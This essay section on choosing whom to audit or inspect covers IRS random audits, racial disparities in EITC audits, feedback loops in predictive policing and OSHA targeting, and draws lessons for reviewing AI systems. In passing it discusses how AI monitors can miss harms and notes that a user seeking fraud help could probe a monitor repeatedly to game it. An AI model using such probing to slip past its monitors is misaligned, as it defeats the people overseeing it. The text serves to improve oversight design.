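Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the same correction to make one set of audits serve both purposes. Their software predicts how much each audit would recover, groups the returns by that prediction, and then draws returns at random, mostly from the groups with the highest predictions. They tested the method on records of the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 600 audits a year.

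| Method | Tax found | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Typical variation around that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Same, but with 10% of audits random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Henderson and colleagues' method | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Their method gave up only about 5% of the revenue and nearly eliminated the bias. However, its estimates varied so much that any single one could easily be further from the truth than the biased estimate. Averaging over many years would reduce that variation but wouldn't remove a bias, and the IRS wants unbiased estimates as a matter of policy. A company that could tolerate some bias might prefer the second row, where a small random share cut the bias by more than half at little cost. That result is good evidence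 for the random-audit floor, although the test used past records, not live audits.

Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the test, 53% of random audits found less than $200, compared with about 37% when auditors always chose the cases with the highest predictions.

### How the choice of target can be unfair

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low to moderate incomes.

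To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants.

| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing what the software predicted reversed the disparity. Better predictions would not have, because the gap kept the same direction when the simulation used actual overclaims instead of predicted ones (2.31% and 1.23%). Black claimants more often made mistakes in claiming a child, which lead to large overclaims of credits. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

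The IRS had a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits. An EITC audit costs the agency about $370 if the claimant has substantial business income and $23 otherwise. By a rough calculation from the simulations, the average audit aimed at credits would find about $5,100 in overclaims and cost $33, while the average audit aimed at total underpayment would find about $10,200 and cost $345. Per dollar spent, the credit audits would find perhaps five times as much.

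A rule that maximises findings per hour could therefore choose the audits that produce the disparity. It would also ignore the burden on taxpayers, whose refunds the IRS typically freezes during an audit. Similarly, if a company reviewing its AI system trained software to find violations that staff could confirm quickly, the software might direct them to crude insults rather than slow financial manipulation, even if the manipulation did more harm.

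Poor data can add to the problem. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, reports that records linking children to their parents had more gaps for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers. The IRS believes these gaps probably raised the audit rate for Black taxpayers. An AI monitor could similarly raise more false flags in a language it processes poorly.

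The commissioner of the IRS (2023) told Congress that internal work had confirmed the general findings. The agency has since cut the number of EITC audits and introduced a new scoring model. But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity, so it will be hard to tell whether the changes have worked.

### How findings send inspectors back to the same places

Overseers usually learn about problems in the places they inspect. If they use the number of problems found to decide where to inspect next, an early chance finding can shape their records for years.

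Suppose 10% of cases are faulty in each of two districts, North and South. By chance, North starts with three recorded faults and South with two. A manager sends 80 of every 100 inspections to whichever district has more recorded faults.

| Round | Inspections, North / South | Faults found, North / South | Total on record, North / South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 / 2 |
| 1 | 80 / 20 | 8 / 2 | 11 / 4 |
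| 2 | 80 / 20 | 8 / 2 | 19 / 6 |
| 3 | 80 / 20 | 8 / 2 | 27 / 8 |

After three rounds, North has more than three times as many recorded faults as South, and the manager may feel that the extra inspections there were justified. Comparing faults per inspection corrects this error. Inspectors found 24 faults in 240 inspections in North and six in 60 in South, a rate of 10% in each, so the next 100 inspections should be split evenly.

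Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that the problem also arises under a milder rule. In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, choosing each with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If the true crime rates are equal and each district starts with one recorded crime, a district's long-run share of visits is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the visits. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the visits.

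They also simulated policing in two parts of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and seven in the other. The drug use estimates implied that the first area should get only 61% of the police, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them.

Their correction discards some findings before they reach the prediction software. If the North gets 80% of the visits, the police ignore 80% of what they find there and 20% of what they find in the South. In the three rounds above, this would leave an average of 4.8 faults from each district. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected model settled close to the right split. The method suits an agency that buys its software and can't change how it works, though an agency that can change its software would waste less information by weighting the findings instead.

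Complaints from the public weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. They help because they don't depend on where officers go. If the true crime rates in two districts were 5% and 20%, and complaints counted as much as officers' findings, Ensign and colleagues' formula would send about 13% of visits to the safer district, which has 20% of the crime. This assumes that people report crimes accurately everywhere. Users of AI systems often can't report problems accurately, as job applicants' silence about hiring algorithms suggests.

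Correcting for search effort has limits. The six faults found in 60 southern inspections are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 20%. If inspectors stopped visiting the South, there would be no data to correct. The correction also assumes that inspectors are equally good at spotting faults in both places. A company whose reviewers recognise 80% of faults in English and 40% in Danish would still underestimate the Danish problem by half relative to the English one, unless it measured the difference with seeded-error tests.

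### Objections to risk scores

Every risk score needs a severity for each harm, and no data can settle how many minor upsets equal one overdose. But complaint-led review also weighs harms against each other, by how readily people complain, and nobody has to defend those weights. A team that writes its weights down can test how much they affect the ranking. In the first section's invented figures, the clinics' dosing tool carried twice the famous chatbot's risk. It would still carry more risk than the chatbot as long as a dosing error counted more than five times as much as a chatbot harm. Two managers who put that ratio at seven and 20 would both rank the dosing tool as riskier.

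Disasters that have never happened pose a harder problem because they leave no record. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone leads inspectors to many firms that comply fully. It also misses firms that under-report injuries or expose workers to dangers that have not yet caused grave harm. Inspectors can still look for those dangers directly. A team doesn't need an accident record to see that an AI agent has permission to delete a company's backups. Risk tiers can guarantee such systems some review, but the team would still have to guess how likely the disaster is.

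People may also change their behaviour once they know how inspectors choose whom to inspect. OSHA's injury figures came from employers, who had a reason to report rates just below the cut-off for the target list. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that they did. However, the cut-offs usually changed every year, and OSHA checked a random sample of employers' reports and fined those who misreported. Someone who wants an AI system's help with fraud can test a monitor many times in an afternoon, so gaming is probably a bigger danger in AI oversight.

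Keeping the rule secret, as the IRS does, helps, but it also makes a disparity like the one in EITC audits harder for outsiders to discover. A company could instead publish its aims and the results of its random audits while keeping the exact signals and thresholds private. Reviewing some cases at random also means nobody can be sure of avoiding review.

The same OSHA data give less reason to expect deterrence. Workplaces just above a cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. Yet among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, those above the cut-off were no safer afterwards. Employers may not have known that they were above the cut-off, since OSHA didn't tell them they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

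Finally, collecting data on small deployers costs money and can intrude on privacy. If 500 of them each spent 20 hours a year on a detailed report, the total would be 10,000 hours. A regulator could instead ask all 500 for a few totals, such as how many decisions their AI systems make, and require the detailed report from a random 50, which would reduce the time spent on detailed reports to 1,000 hours. Totals reveal little about individuals, but checking for unfairness may require more sensitive information. Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate taxpayers' race to measure the racial gap, and some people would object to that even for this purpose.

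### Would it work for AI review?

All of this evidence comes from other fields, but some of it should apply to AI oversight. The math of feedback loops is the same for any team that learns only from the cases it opens. OSHA's lottery shows that better choices about what to inspect could plausibly do as much good as doubling the number of inspections under the old rule.

The gain may not be as large for AI oversight. A factory's injuries over four years predict next year's well because its machines and work change slowly, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. A reviewer reading an agent's transcript may also have no independent record of what happened, whereas a tax auditor can ask for receipts. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, Johnson, Levine and Toffel summarise their results and caution that agencies must weigh the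 gains against the difficulty of explaining how machine-learning software chooses its targets.

A live comparison would be more convincing than a simulation. The IRS planned one for EITC audits, a pilot to test a machine-learning model against its existing selection rules. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the agency expected results about a year after the pilot began. Staff cuts may make such work harder. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. FedScoop reports that one IRS official feared the agency might shelve a model for flagging returns because it "may no longer have staff to conduct the audits." Others warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training such models.

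An AI company could run its own test by copying OSHA's lottery. It would randomly assign its small products to two groups and give each group the same number of reviewer hours, directed by expected harm in one group and by complaints in the other. After six months, reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from would check a random sample from each. If complaint-led review left faults in 2% of cases, the company would need to check about 2,300 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that risk-based review had halved the rate. It would need to check more if faults clustered in a few products, which they probably would. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years for the first 4,600 checks alone.
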